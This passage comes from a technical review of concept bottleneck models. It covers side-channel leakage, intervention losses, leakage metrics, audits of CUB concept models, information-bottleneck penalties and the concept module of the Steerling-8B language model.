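- Localization: *I*(*Y*; *C̄*ᵢ | *R*ᵢ, *Ĉ*₋ᵢ) ≈ *I*(*Y*; *C*ᵢ | *C*₋ᵢ)

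The subscript −*i* means every concept except *i*. Sufficiency requires the residual to contain everything in the photograph that helps identify the species but is missing from the concepts, such as an unlisted crown stripe. Localization requires each score to add as much information about the species, given the rest of the layer, as the true concept adds given the other true concepts. If the extra units already encode bill colour, the score for "black bill" adds nothing, so localization fails.

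To train for this, he adds the task loss that the model incurs when every concept has its true value:

*L*_int = E[*L*(*f*(*g*(*x* | *C* := *c*)), *y*)]

Here *g*(*x* | *C* := *c*) is the concept layer after a full intervention, with the residual unchanged. The lowest possible value of this loss is *H*(*Y* | *C*) − *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*) (see the section on information theory). *H*(*Y* | *C*) is fixed, so minimising the loss maximises *I*(*Y*; *R* | *C*), the information needed for sufficiency. Computing the loss takes only one more pass through the label predictor, and adding it lengthened the training of a concept embedding model by 10%.

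The loss does not directly enforce localization. Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesizes that it occurs because gradient descent tends to find simple solutions. When the true bill colour is always supplied in a known unit, the encoder only has to learn the rest, and encoding the colour again would be redundant. As evidence, he trained an opaque network with this loss and no concept loss, writing the true concept values into 22 of its units. Those units came to predict their concepts with an average AUROC of 0.81, and the network responded to corrections.

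His main test used a hybrid model with the 22 bird concepts and 500 extra units:

| | Hybrid with full-intervention loss | Independent model |
|---|---|---|
| Species accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Average concept AUROC | 0.937 | 0.939 |

The hybrid also improved greatly with corrections, and after several it was more accurate than the independent model with all 22 concepts corrected. Havasi and colleagues had avoided the problem in a similar way, by training the label predictor on the true concepts together with the side channel.

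The result shows that corrections can remain useful when capacity is added, but CUB is a favourable test. The true values of the 22 concepts identify 84.9% of the birds, whereas the opaque network in Marcou and colleagues' experiments identified 64.8% from the photographs. During training with the full-intervention loss, the concept inputs are therefore better evidence than the image, and a label predictor that ignored them would incur a large loss. The incentive to use the concepts is weaker when their labels describe what is visible in one photograph instead of a whole species.

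The loss also made hybrid models respond strongly to corrections on other datasets, including SUN, which has about 20 scene photographs for each of its 717 classes. In some of the SUN models, Espinosa Zarlenga also randomly switched off 75% of the extra units during training to stop them from memorising the images.

### Do similar weights mean similar reasoning?

A model can respond to corrections and still reason in a way that no expert would recognise. To test for this, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each species in the hybrid and independent models. The two models shared 4.31 of the five on average, compared with 4.45 for two independent models with different random seeds. A hybrid trained without the full-intervention loss shared only 2.01 with the independent model. He concludes that the hybrid uses concepts much as the independent model does, and asks why only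 the independent model should count as interpretable.

The overlap supports only the claim that the two models agree on which concepts matter most for each species. It does not show how much the concepts matter compared with everything else. If each of the 500 extra units contributed 0.05 to a species' total, together they would add 25, while five concepts contributing 2 each would add 10. Yet none of the extra units would appear among the five largest weights.

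A ranking by weight also depends on the scale of the units. Concept scores lie between 0 and 1, but the extra units have no such limit. Multiplying an extra unit's output by ten and dividing its weights by ten leaves every prediction the same but moves the unit down the ranking. Ranking units by each weight times its unit's typical variation would avoid this problem.

The comparison also involved no people. The independent model learned its weights from species-level labels, so the weights reflect whatever distinguishes 200 fixed lists of concepts, one for each species. A birder might rely on quite different marks. To test the claim about expert reasoning, researchers would need to ask experts which concepts they use to identify each species, or check whether experts can predict the model's answers.

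Espinosa Zarlenga replies to such objections that any model with an incomplete list of concepts can only partly explain its predictions, whether or not it leaks. An incomplete list does only partly explain the bird's species, but it can fully explain the model's output. Anyone with the 22 concept values and the weights can recompute a hard independent model's answers, including the wrong ones. For the hybrid, they would also need 500 unnamed numbers. His stronger argument is that a partial explanation of an accurate model may be worth more than a full explanation of one that is wrong half the time.

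### Correcting only some of the concepts

The full-intervention loss trains the model for the case in which a person corrects every concept, but a busy user will correct only a few. Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026) studied such partial interventions in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*. They call an intervention harmful if it raises the average task loss.

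A counterexample proves that approximate sufficiency and exact localization do not rule out harm. In it, a known concept *C* and an unknown concept *U* are independent fair coin flips, and the label is *Y* = *C* + *bU*. The encoder gets *C* wrong with probability *p*. The extra unit stores 1 if the *predicted* concept differs from *U* and 0 otherwise. The label predictor combines the predicted concept with the extra unit to recover *U*.

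When *b* = 100, *C* = 1 and *U* = 0, the right answer is 1. If the encoder wrongly predicts 0 for the concept, the extra unit stores 0 because the prediction equals *U*. The label predictor recovers *U* = 0 and outputs 0, an error of 1. If a person then corrects the concept to 1, the extra unit still stores 0, which indicates that the concept equals *U*. The label predictor therefore computes *U* as 1 and outputs 101, an error of 100. With *p* = 0.01, correcting the concept raises the average squared error from 0.01 to 100, although sufficiency falls short by only 0.08 bits.

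The example shows how a true correction can corrupt the meaning of an unlabelled unit, but it is a weaker objection to Espinosa Zarlenga's proposal than it may seem. He had already said that no property of the representation alone guarantees a good response, since the response also depends on the label predictor. The full-intervention loss would also heavily penalise the predictor used in the example. Finally, the harm depends on measuring squared error, since the model gets the same answers wrong before and after the correction.

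The experiments on CUB address the training method itself. Verghese and colleagues built 80 lists of 50 concepts and trained three hybrids with 32 extra units on each. They then corrected the concepts in 512 random orders and recorded the change in cross-entropy:

| Training | After all 50 corrections | Largest harm on the way | Orders with some harm | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary joint loss | +0.0198 | not compared here | not compared here | 77.9% |
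| With full-intervention loss | −0.0019 | 0.0054 | 91.2% | 78.2% |
| With monotonic loss as well | not compared here | 0.0004 | 51.4% | 78.1% |

The full-intervention loss made complete correction slightly helpful, but nine in ten correction orders still passed through a harmful state. Verghese and colleagues count any rise in loss above 0.00000001 as harmful, but even the largest average rise, 0.0054, lowers the typical probability of the right species by only about half a percent of its value.

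Correcting all 50 concepts helped just as little, improving the loss by only 0.0019. On the 22-concept task, by contrast, corrections raised the accuracy of Marcou and colleagues' model from 68% to above 90%. The labels probably explain much of this difference. Verghese and colleagues used crowd workers' labels for each photograph, which they estimate left 60% to 86% of the uncertainty about the species unresolved. Such labels add little to a model that already identifies 78% of the birds from the image. The model designs and concept lists also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

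To reduce harm along the way, Verghese and colleagues add a monotonic loss. During training, they pick a random set *S* of corrected concepts and one more concept *i*, and penalise any increase in the task loss ℓ:

*L*_mono = E[max(0, ℓ(*S* ∪ {*i*}) − ℓ(*S*))]

This loss can directly change only the extra units and the label predictor, not the concept scores. It cut the largest harm by 93% with almost no drop in accuracy. However, it is too strict as a standard for single photographs, because even an ideal reasoner sometimes becomes less sure of the right answer after learning a true fact. For example, learning that a cuckoo has a long tail can make a magpie seem more likely.

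Marcou and colleagues instead update the extra units when a person corrects a concept. They put the covariances between extra units and concepts into the formula that Vandenhirtz and colleagues use to update related concepts. In the coin example, such an update could in principle adjust the extra unit for the change in its reference point. With the full-intervention loss, their model responded to corrections about equally well with 20 and 500 extra units. They did not test the same model with the covariances set to zero, so this result may be due mostly to the loss.

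### Limiting and measuring the side channel

Kalampalikis and colleagues limit the side channel by randomly switching it all off during training, so that the label predictor must sometimes use only the concepts. On the clothing pictures with eight concepts, the side channel raised their model's accuracy from 57.1% to 92.4%, close to the ordinary network's 92.7%. With a complete set of eleven concepts, it added only 0.1 points. The extra units varied most for classes that the eight concepts cannot separate, such as T-shirts and shirts, and stayed nearly constant for trousers and dresses.

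They also measure each route's share of the work with Shapley values, which average what a group of inputs adds over the possible orders of adding the groups. If *v* is the reduction in loss from a set of inputs, the concepts' value is

φ_c = ½ *v*(concepts) + ½ [*v*(both) − *v*(side channel)]

and concept channel importance is φ_c divided by *v*(both). In the example with eight traits, suppose the side channel holds only the two unnamed ones. The concepts' value is then ½ × 6 + ½ × (8 − 2) = 6 bits out of 8, an importance of 0.75. If the side channel holds all eight, the value falls to ½ × 6 + ½ × (8 − 8) = 3 bits, an importance of 0.38. Kalampalikis and colleagues ask for more than 0.5. Switching the side channel off more often raised the importance of the concepts, and models with higher importance gained more from corrections.

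Debot and Marra propose a measure that is easier to read, the sidechannel independence score. It is the share of predictions that stay the same when the side channel's value no longer depends on the image. For 1,000 test images, they give a margin of error of 2 percentage points, but the inequality they cite gives about 4.3.

This score can reveal reliance on the side channel that the completeness score misses. If the concepts determine the label and the side channel also encodes it, the extra network of Havasi and colleagues can predict the side channel's value from the concepts. Completeness is then 1, even if the label predictor uses only the side channel. Debot and Marra's score would be low, because the replacement value contains no information about the image.

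Models trained only for accuracy scored low on independence from the side channel, even on a task where the concepts were sufficient and the label predictor could have used them. Penalising the difference between predictions with and without the side channel raised the scores and made the models respond more to corrections. In one linear model that judged whether a face was young, accuracy fell only from 84.94% to 84.75%, and the largest weights moved from unnamed units to concepts such as "gray hair". But when the task needed a non-linear rule, linear models could not be both accurate and independent of the side channel.

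Debot and Marra also point out that a model can respond well to corrections and still make substantial use of its side channel. Espinosa Zarlenga's hybrid is a likely example. If switching off its extra units reduced its accuracy to the independent model's level, at least 26% of its predictions would change, and its independence score would be at most 0.74.

Reliance on a side channel matters most when the input is poor. De Santis and colleagues mixed images with an equal amount of random noise. A model that computed its concept weights from the image without restriction recovered poorly, even after they corrected every concept. The corrections fixed the concept values, but the model still computed the weights from the noisy image.

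## Audits of where the accuracy comes from

A concept bottleneck model that is as accurate as an ordinary network may be relying on its concepts, or its concept scores may be carrying information about the label in some other form. Task accuracy and concept accuracy can look the same in both cases. Researchers therefore audit trained models by measuring what other information the scores contain, which part of the image each score depends on, and how much accuracy remains when the concept layer can carry little besides its concepts.

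### Odd and even digits

In joint training, the label loss acts directly on the concept scores, so some leakage is expected. In 2021, *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* reported leakage even in an encoder trained without the label. The task was to tell odd handwritten digits from even ones using two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". The dataset contained no 4s or 5s, so both concepts were absent from every image, and a predictor given the true concepts could only guess. But a label predictor trained on the encoder's soft scores got 69% of the digits right.

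The scores were useful because they were continuous. A digit that looks somewhat like a 4 gets a higher score than one that looks nothing like it, so the score contains some information about the digit's shape. The "is a 4" score correlated at −0.72 with position along the direction in which the images varied most, and that position alone was enough to tell odd from even 86% of the time.

Margeloiu, Ashman and colleagues (2021), in *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?*, jointly trained models on the knee x-rays with only one concept in the layer, and compared each model with a predictor given the true value of the same concept. The jointly trained models had typical errors of 0.44 to 0.50 of a grade, compared with 0.59 to 0.80 for the predictors. The best of these models used one of the two least informative concepts, yet it matched the ordinary network that Koh and colleagues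 had trained. One unit can encode all the information about arthritis severity because severity is a single number.

Leakage is probably milder in the full x-ray model, where the label loss acts on ten units instead of one. It can also improve accuracy less there, because the list of concepts is nearly complete. A predictor's error fell to 0.16 when it was given all ten true concepts, although the zeros that Koh and colleagues entered for missing ratings may account for part of this drop.

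### Two scores for leakage

Parisini and colleagues turned these observations into two measures. The concepts-task leakage score compares how much a predicted concept reveals about the label with how much the true concept reveals:

CTLᵢ = max(0, [*I*(*ĉ*ᵢ; *Y*) − *I*(*c*ᵢ; *Y*)] / *H*(*Y*))

The interconcept leakage score does the same for pairs of concepts:

ICLᵢⱼ = max(0, *I*(*ĉ*ᵢ; *ĉ*ⱼ) / √(*H*(*ĉ*ᵢ)*H*(*ĉ*ⱼ)) − *I*(*c*ᵢ; *c*ⱼ) / √(*H*(*c*ᵢ)*H*(*c*ⱼ)))

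Averaging over concepts, or over pairs of concepts, gives one figure for each kind of leakage for the whole model. In the earlier example with two concepts, a score that had become a copy of the label would carry 0.81 bits about the label, 0.50 more than it should, so its concepts-task leakage would be 0.50/0.81, or 0.62.

These scores can distinguish models with the same accuracy. Parisini and colleagues trained two soft models on synthetic pictures of coloured solids, changing only the weight on the concept loss, which was 0.1 or 0.01. Both models predicted every concept and label correctly. Replacing the predicted concepts with the true ones left label accuracy unchanged for the model with weight 0.1 but lowered it by 67 percentage points for the model with weight 0.01. Both leakage scores were higher for the model with weight 0.01.

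Across eight datasets, the concepts-task score correlated at 0.49 to 0.84 with the accuracy lost to leakage when every concept was corrected. On CUB the correlation was 0.72, and for the interconcept score it was 0.67.

Parisini and colleagues then varied the training conditions. Leakage rose when the concept loss had little weight and when the layer passed on logits instead of probabilities. It also rose in 14 of 15 comparisons when they removed concepts from the list, and in seven of nine when a linear label predictor had to learn a non-linear rule. A larger weight on the concept loss reduced leakage but never eliminated it, and a very large weight sometimes increased it again. Missing concepts and a weak label predictor should both lower a concept model's accuracy, but leakage tends to hide the drop that researchers would hope to measure.

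The concepts-task score considers one unit at a time, so it misses information that two scores reveal only in combination. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, measure the whole layer at once:

*I*(*Y*; *Ĉ* | *C*) = *H*(*Y* | *C*) − *H*(*Y* | *Ĉ*, *C*)

One way to estimate leakage is to train one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the predicted ones, then take the difference between their losses. In tests on synthetic data, this estimate generally fell as the built-in leakage was reduced. A few estimates were negative, which is impossible for the true quantity, so small values should be interpreted with care.

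On CUB, this measure would be zero for every model trained and tested on the species-level labels, because those labels leave no uncertainty about the species.

A low leakage score can also mean that the model ignores its concepts. Skirzyński and colleagues measured a concepts-task leakage of 0.052 for plain concept scores, 0.098 for concept vectors and 0.108 for the probabilistic model, but only 0.002 for the energy-based model. That model predicts the label from the image instead of from its concepts, so encoding the label in its concept scores would not improve its label predictions.

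Models that get their concept labels from an image–text model have the same problem. In *If Concept Bottlenecks Are the Question, Are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Passerini and colleagues (2025) tested LaBo, Label-free CBM and VLG-CBM against expert annotations on three datasets. To measure leakage, they tried to predict the label from the concepts that should help least, and checked whether the models' predicted values for those concepts worked better than the true values. They found no strong link between a model's task accuracy and the quality of its concepts.

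### What the concepts on CUB can explain

Saralajew and colleagues published the most detailed audit of CUB in October 2026. It starts from the result mentioned earlier that the best classifier, a small neural network, identified only 37.5% of the birds from the crowd workers' marks on each photograph. Published concept models exceed 70% accuracy with the same list of concepts.

Parisini and colleagues also trained a predictor on CUB's true concepts, and it reached 100% accuracy. The two results differ by more than 60 points because Parisini and colleagues used species-level labels, which count a concept as true if it is typical of the species rather than if it is marked on the photograph.

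Saralajew and colleagues treat 37.5% as the centre of a range, not a strict upper limit, because mistakes in the workers' marks lower the figure and yes-or-no marks omit details that a network could fairly use, such as how dark a brown wing is. Even a wide range would leave much of the accuracy above 70% unexplained.

Concept accuracy raises a similar doubt. The models in the audit matched the species-level labels on 95% of image–concept pairs, whereas a model that reported exactly what the workers saw would match only about 82%. Measured against the workers' marks, the same models scored only 81%. Worker error could account for part of the difference, but when a leg is hidden, a model can get its colour right only by inferring it from the rest of the bird.

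### Probing the concept scores

Saralajew and colleagues next tested whether a model's predictions depend on the concept scores it displays. For each trained model, they fitted a new linear classifier, called a probe, to the scores alone. If the probe is much less accurate than the model, some of the model's accuracy comes from something other than the scores. They repeated the test with each score rounded to "present" or "absent".

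| Model | Concept labels in training | Model's own accuracy | Probe on scores | Probe on rounded scores |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One score per concept | Species-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 68.5% |
| Concept vectors | Species-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 69.5% |
| One score per concept | Per photograph | 58.2% | 57.2% | 52.1% |
| Concept vectors | Per photograph | 67.5% | 52.2% | 38.8% |

With per-photograph labels, accuracy fell 15 points when the probe used only the embedding model's 112 concept scores. A probe on the model's concept vectors recovered the loss and reached 68.6%. A user who read only the scores would therefore miss much of what the prediction depended on.

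The gap with species-level labels is less certain. The plain model predicts labels only from its concept scores, yet it also has a gap, of 3.6 points, probably because its label predictor was trained together with the encoder, while the probe was trained later. An error of that size could explain about half of the embedding model's 7.2-point gap.

Rounding made almost no difference under species-level labels, because the resulting list of zeros and ones works as a code for the species. In another check, Saralajew and colleagues identified 70.5% of the birds by rounding the embedding model's scores and finding the species with the most similar list.

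The result for the plain model trained on per-photograph labels is harder to interpret. Species predictions from its rounded scores were correct for 52.1% of the birds, compared with 37.5% for predictions from the workers' marks. The scores may contain species information that the concepts lack, or the network may label wings and bills more consistently than thousands of different workers did.

### Restricting the model to small patches

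A score for "black bill" can carry species information if it depends on the whole bird. To limit this, Saralajew and colleagues replaced ResNet-50, a standard image network, with BagNet, a variant whose features each depend on only a small square of the photograph. Each concept had its own features, and its score was the best match anywhere in the photograph. They trained these models on the species-level concept labels alone, then fitted a probe to the scores.

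| Area behind each feature | Concept accuracy | Species accuracy of probe |
|---|---|---|
| Most or all of the picture | 95.8% | 72.1% |
| 33 × 33 pixels | 90.4% | 42.8% |
| 17 × 17 pixels | 84.0% | 32.0% |
| 9 × 9 pixels | 76.2% | 15.9% |

The pictures measured 224 by 224 pixels, so the largest patch covered about 2% of a picture. Saralajew and colleagues conclude that most of the species information in the ResNet-50 scores came from outside such patches. They also note that 42.8% is close to what the workers' marks support.

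But part of the drop must have another cause. With patches of 33 pixels, the model got about 11 concepts wrong per photograph instead of five, and a predictor loses accuracy when its concepts are wrong, whether or not they leak. Some concepts, such as the bird's size and shape, also require a view of the whole bird. The match with the workers' marks is less close than it appears, since the same design reached only 25.2% when trained on those marks. Saralajew and colleagues themselves caution that changing the backbone may alter more than the patch size.

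Their test of joint training avoids this problem because the backbone stayed the same. Adding the label loss to the model with 33-pixel patches raised the probe's accuracy at identifying species from the scores from 42.8% to 55.0%, but lowered concept accuracy from 90.4% to 70.6%.

Species information can also enter through the overall size of the scores. In a standard model, a concept's score, or logit, is the length of the photograph's feature vector times the length of the concept's weight vector times the cosine of the angle between them. The lengths accounted for 99.7% of the variation in the scores, and photographs with long feature vectors tended to have many extreme scores. Setting all the lengths to 1 lowered concept accuracy only from 82.8% to 81.6%, but cut species accuracy from 39.8% to 3.4%. Saralajew and colleagues infer that the lengths carried species information. Setting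 the lengths to 1 also confined the scores to between −1 and 1, which may have made them harder for the label predictor to learn from.

### Where each score gets its evidence

Because each BagNet feature covers a known patch of the image, Saralajew and colleagues could trace every score to the location that produced it. They counted how often that location was within about 34 pixels of the correct part of the bird. The count included only concepts that were present, correctly predicted and visible.

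| Part the concept describes | Trained on species-level labels | Trained on per-photograph labels |
|---|---|---|
| Head and bill | 80% | 59% |
| Body | 18% | 46% |
| Wing | 21% | 39% |
| Tail | 1% | 8% |
| Leg | 3% | 4% |

Under species-level labels, the model often used the head to predict the colour of the belly or the wing. The head distinguishes species well, and every photograph of a species has the same concept labels, so the model can predict all of them from the head. Labelling each photograph separately weakens this shortcut because the belly's label can differ between photographs in which the head looks the same. Tails and legs remained difficult under both kinds of label, perhaps because they are small.

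Margeloiu and colleagues had seen signs of this in 2021. Their maps of the pixels that influenced "wing pattern" covered the whole bird, even in an independently trained model, but they suspected that their mapping methods might not suit concept models. The patches are stronger evidence because they don't depend on a mapping method.

Saralajew and colleagues used another test, which works on any model. They blurred the part of an image that a concept describes and measured how far the concept's score fell. In the patch-based model, scores fell by 0.44 on a scale from −1 to 1, which was 0.36 more than when they blurred a random area. In the embedding model, scores fell by only 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, which was 0.02 more than for a random area. Yet the blur changed that model's predicted species 19% of the time, with almost nothing in the concept scores to explain it.

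The sigmoid may exaggerate this contrast. A large fall in the logit, from 6 to 4, lowers the score only from 0.998 to 0.982. Reporting logits as well would show whether the embedding model's concepts were really insensitive to the blurred parts.

The audit did not test corrections, but its results suggest how they could go wrong. If the score for "yellow belly" depends on the head, the label predictor learns to use that score as evidence about the species as a whole. A birder who checks the belly and corrects the score then changes a number that the predictor uses as evidence about more than the belly.

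### Making the layer carry only its concepts

Another way to find out how much of the accuracy comes from the concepts is to train the model so that little else can get through. Almudévar and colleagues do this with the penalty on *I*(*Z*; *X* | *C*) described earlier. Their full training objective, to be maximised, is

log *q*(*y* | *z*) + β Σⱼ log *q*(*c*ⱼ | *z*ⱼ) − γ Σⱼ KL(*p*(*z*ⱼ | *x*) ‖ *q*(*z*ⱼ | *c*ⱼ))

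The first two terms reward correct labels and correct concepts, as in ordinary joint training. The last term measures how far the distribution of a unit's score given the photograph is from a distribution that depends only on the concept. For a yes-or-no concept, both are normal distributions with variance 1, so the term reduces to half the squared distance between the encoder's output and +3 or −3. A larger γ penalizes this distance more heavily.

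They call the result a minimal concept bottleneck model, and they tested it with deliberately incomplete lists of concepts. One test used the MPI3D shape-naming task described earlier, in which the concepts reveal little about the answer. For CIFAR-10, AwA2 and CUB, they kept only some of the available concepts.

| Model | MPI3D | CIFAR-10 | CUB | AwA2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 100.0% | 72.1% | 77.4% | 91.6% |
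| Ordinary concept model | 99.9% | 73.8% | 77.6% | 91.1% |
| Minimal, low γ | 92.7% | 72.4% | 78.3% | 90.6% |
| Minimal, medium γ | 46.0% | 70.8% | 77.4% | 90.1% |
| Minimal, high γ | 24.9% | 70.5% | 73.5% | 88.7% |

On MPI3D, the ordinary concept model appeared to lose no accuracy, while the strictest minimal model lost 75 points. Both models predicted every concept correctly, so the difference came from leakage.

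To check whether the penalty worked, Almudévar and colleagues measured how much information the scores contained about unlisted properties beyond what the listed concepts provided. On MPI3D, this extra information fell from 28% of the uncertainty about those properties to zero. On CIFAR-10, it fell only from 18.5% to 17.6%. Since most of the extra information remained on CIFAR-10, the small loss of accuracy there is not evidence that a faithful layer would lose little accuracy.

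On CUB, the share started at only 3.8% and fell to 2.4%. Species-level labels probably explain the low starting point, since even part of the list nearly identifies the species and leaves little else to reveal. The penalty also does not control which part of the image a score is based on. A "yellow belly" unit that relied on the head could fully satisfy it, as long as the score matched the label.

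Correcting concepts worked better in the minimal models. With ordinary joint training, correcting several concepts sometimes increased the error. The minimal models with low and medium γ improved most on CIFAR-10 and CUB, especially when only some concepts were corrected. On AwA2, where little information leaked in any model, all the designs responded about equally well.

### A penalty that raised accuracy

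*Concepts' Information Bottleneck Models*, from February 2026, also adds a penalty on information but reports higher accuracy. With *Z* for the encoder's features and *Ĉ* for the concept scores, its objective is to maximise

*I*(*Z*; *Ĉ*) + *I*(*Ĉ*; *Y*) − β*I*(*X*; *Ĉ*)

In practice, the usual concept and label losses replace the first two terms. The paper tests two versions of the penalty. One replaces the information terms with a bound built from entropies, and the other, shown in the table, estimates *I*(*X*; *Ĉ*) directly. The last dataset, aPY, contains photographs of objects and animals with annotated attributes.

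| Model | CUB | AwA2 | aPY |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network | 91.9% | 89.3% | 86.6% |
| Soft concepts, joint training | 70.8% | 87.6% | 79.7% |
| The same with the penalty | 72.6% | 87.4% | 86.0% |
| Soft concepts, independent training | 63.9% | 85.2% | 79.2% |
| The same with the penalty | 64.6% | 85.3% | 84.8% |

The penalty also made corrections more helpful. On CUB, it raised the jointly trained soft model's average accuracy over a series of corrections from 54% to 65%. With the penalty, accuracy rose steadily with each corrected group, whereas without it, accuracy dipped partway through.

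These gains seem to contradict the results from minimal models, but the two penalties act on different quantities. The concept scores depend only on the photograph, so the information they hold about it splits into two parts:

*I*(*X*; *Ĉ*) = *I*(*Ĉ*; *C*) + *I*(*Ĉ*; *X* | *C*)

Almudévar and colleagues penalise the information each unit carries beyond its true concept. The 2026 penalty applies to all the information, including information about the concepts, and discourages both kinds equally. The 2026 objective also rewards information about the label from any source, including leakage. A model could therefore score well by discarding irrelevant background and keeping an unnamed feature that identifies the species.

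The paper's measurements fit this reading. Plain concept models compressed the photograph more than penalised models did, and the penalised models held more information about the label. The paper argues that plain models discard useful features along with the noise. That may be why accuracy rose. If so, the improvement comes from better training and is weak evidence about how much accuracy is lost by making concepts faithful.

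The paper also reports less leakage. On CUB, the oracle impurity score, which measures how well each predicted concept reveals the others, fell from 4.7 to 2.0 in the soft joint model. But a hard, independently trained model, which has much less opportunity to leak, scored 3.8. Parisini and colleagues had already criticised the measure for giving high values to hard models and varying widely when they repeated it.

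### Earlier reports of a small accuracy cost

In many of the comparisons in earlier sections, a concept layer lowered accuracy by only a few points. Those accuracy figures are sound, but the loss may be small because the layer let through information other than the concepts, as it did on MPI3D.

The bird results need the most revision. In Koh and colleagues' comparison, the independent model's gap of 6.7 points is a better estimate of the accuracy lost to the bottleneck than the joint model's 2.6, because its label predictor could not learn to use leaked information. But the independent model could still use any visual cue to predict a species' fixed list of labels. If it had to predict each concept from the visible part that the concept describes, the gap could be as large as 40 points, judging by the workers' marks, or considerably smaller with more careful annotation. The animal dataset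 AwA2 has the same weakness, because its attributes also describe whole classes instead of single pictures.

The x-ray result is more convincing. Its concept labels describe individual images, and even the independently trained model made slightly smaller errors than the ordinary network. The kind of leakage that Margeloiu and colleagues found in joint models cannot easily explain these smaller errors, though the zeros entered for missing ratings might have contributed.

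Saralajew and colleagues agree with Espinosa Zarlenga that some leakage can be useful when the list of concepts is incomplete, so they do not want to remove every source of extra accuracy. They ask researchers to report, alongside task accuracy, how well a probe does on the concept scores and how well a classifier does on the true concepts alone. If a model shows where in the image its scores come from, they would also check those locations against the marked parts of the bird.

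## Scaling experiments on language models

Text generation is the hardest case for a concept bottleneck. A bird classifier selects one of 200 species per photograph, while a language model selects from tens of thousands of tokens for every token it writes. Sorting finished texts by topic is much easier, and AnyBottle did it well with a short list of concepts. Writing an article also requires grammar, spelling, names and facts, and a readable list of topics contains almost none of these. For example, a passage's topic being dessert does not determine whether its next word is "the", "cream" or "she".

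A model that passed on only such topics could not write a fluent sentence, so concept models that generate data add an unlabeled channel, much like the side channels of image models. Aya Ismail and others introduced this design in 2024 as the concept bottleneck generative model. It has a set of named concepts and a set of unnamed ones, and a training penalty pushes their vectors towards right angles to keep the two sets from encoding the same thing. Researchers have since used the approach for protein sequences and for simulating changes to single cells. Backpack language models, from 2023, give each word several "sense vectors" instead of named concepts.

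All of these models are much smaller than Steerling-8B, which Ismail's company, Guide Labs, released in February 2026. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the company's own paper, describes how the model was built and tested. Only one of the tests below comes from outside the company.

### How the concept module works

Steerling-8B writes by diffusion. It starts with a block of 64 masked tokens and fills them in over several steps, in any order, using the text before the block as context. At each position, the network computes a hidden state *h* of 4,096 numbers. An ordinary language model would pass *h* straight to the output layer, which here has a vocabulary of 100,281 tokens. Steerling-8B first takes *h* apart:

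1. One part of the module gives each of 33,732 named concepts a score *k*ᵢ between 0 and 1. Every concept has a learned vector *K*ᵢ of 4,096 numbers. The module multiplies each vector by its score and adds up the results to get *k̂*.
2. A second part does the same for 101,196 concepts without names, which the model discovers during training. Their sum is *û*.
3. The module subtracts both sums from *h*. What remains is the residual, ε = *h* − *k̂* − *û*.

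The output layer receives the sum *k̂* + *û* + ε. It is linear, so the logit for token *y*, with output weights *W*ᵧ, splits into three terms:

ℓᵧ = *W*ᵧ · *k̂* + *W*ᵧ · *û* + *W*ᵧ · ε

The first term is a sum of *k*ᵢ(*W*ᵧ · *K*ᵢ) over the named concepts, so each concept's contribution can be computed exactly. To use invented numbers, if "Risk and Danger" has a score of 0.8 and the dot product of its vector and the weights for "diversify" is 0.5, the concept adds 0.4 to the logit for that word. In a published example, the model advised against putting all one's savings into one stock, and the named concepts that contributed most were "Risk and Danger" and "Investing and Capital Markets".

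To get concept labels, Guide Labs extracted tags from millions of documents, merged them into the list of named concepts, and trained a small network to label about 11 billion chunks of text. A label records that a concept occurs somewhere in a chunk but not at which token. The concept loss therefore compares the label with the probability that at least one token expresses the concept:

*k*(chunk) = 1 − ∏ₜ (1 − *k*ₜ)

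If three tokens have scores of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.5, the chunk's score is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.64.

The discovered concepts are trained with two more losses. One trains them to reproduce the part of *h* that the true named concepts leave unexplained, and the other penalises linear correlation between *û* and *k̂*. To limit leakage, training also sometimes replaces the predicted named concepts with the labelled ones (teacher forcing). Koh and colleagues' independent training does this at every step.

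### A layer wider than the hidden state

The concept module has 134,928 units for named and discovered concepts, about 33 times as many as the hidden state. In the last stage of training, Guide Labs limited each token to its 32 strongest named concepts and 128 strongest discovered ones. Even with this limit, the choice of named concepts alone can carry about 364 bits of information, while 17 bits are enough to identify any token. The module's width also does not add to the gradient loss at the output layer, because the hidden state is narrower than the module.

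The residual matters more than the width because it contains whatever the concepts leave out, so the three parts add up to *h*. An appendix to *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* acknowledges that the output layer therefore receives exactly the hidden state it would have received without the module. The module breaks the prediction into parts, but it acts as a bottleneck only to the extent that training interferes with the residual, by applying dropout to it at a rate of 10% at first and 30% later.

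Steerling-8B is therefore closer to Koh and colleagues' network that predicted concepts as a side task than to their concept bottleneck model. The side-task network lost no accuracy. One would expect a small loss of ability from a design like Steerling-8B's, so such a loss is little evidence of how much ability a model with a strict bottleneck layer would lose.

The residual ε also complicates corrections. If a user changes a concept's score and the module then recomputes ε, the change cancels out exactly, so an edit has an effect only if ε keeps its old value.

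*Scaling Interpretable Language Models to 8 Billion Parameters* (Ismail, Nguyen and Adebayo, 2025) describes an earlier, stricter design from Guide Labs. Its module passes on only *k̂* + *û*, so every prediction has to go through a named or discovered concept.

### Changing the module's capacity

Before the main run, Guide Labs varied one setting at a time in a model with a 1.5-billion-parameter backbone. In HellaSwag, one of the ability tests, a model picks the sensible ending of a passage from four options. "Concept share" is the part of each prediction that comes from named and discovered concepts together. "Match with names" is how well the tokens a concept promotes fit its name, as rated from 1 to 5 by another language model.

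| Change | Language ability | Concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Five discovered concepts per named one instead of three | No gain | No change |
| Full-size vectors for discovered concepts instead of compressed ones | No gain | Concept share about 0.90 instead of 0.80 |
| No residual | HellaSwag about 31% instead of 36%, clearly higher loss | Concept share 1.0 by construction |
| Teacher forcing of named concepts reduced to zero instead of half the time | No change | Match with names about 2.6 instead of 3.7 |

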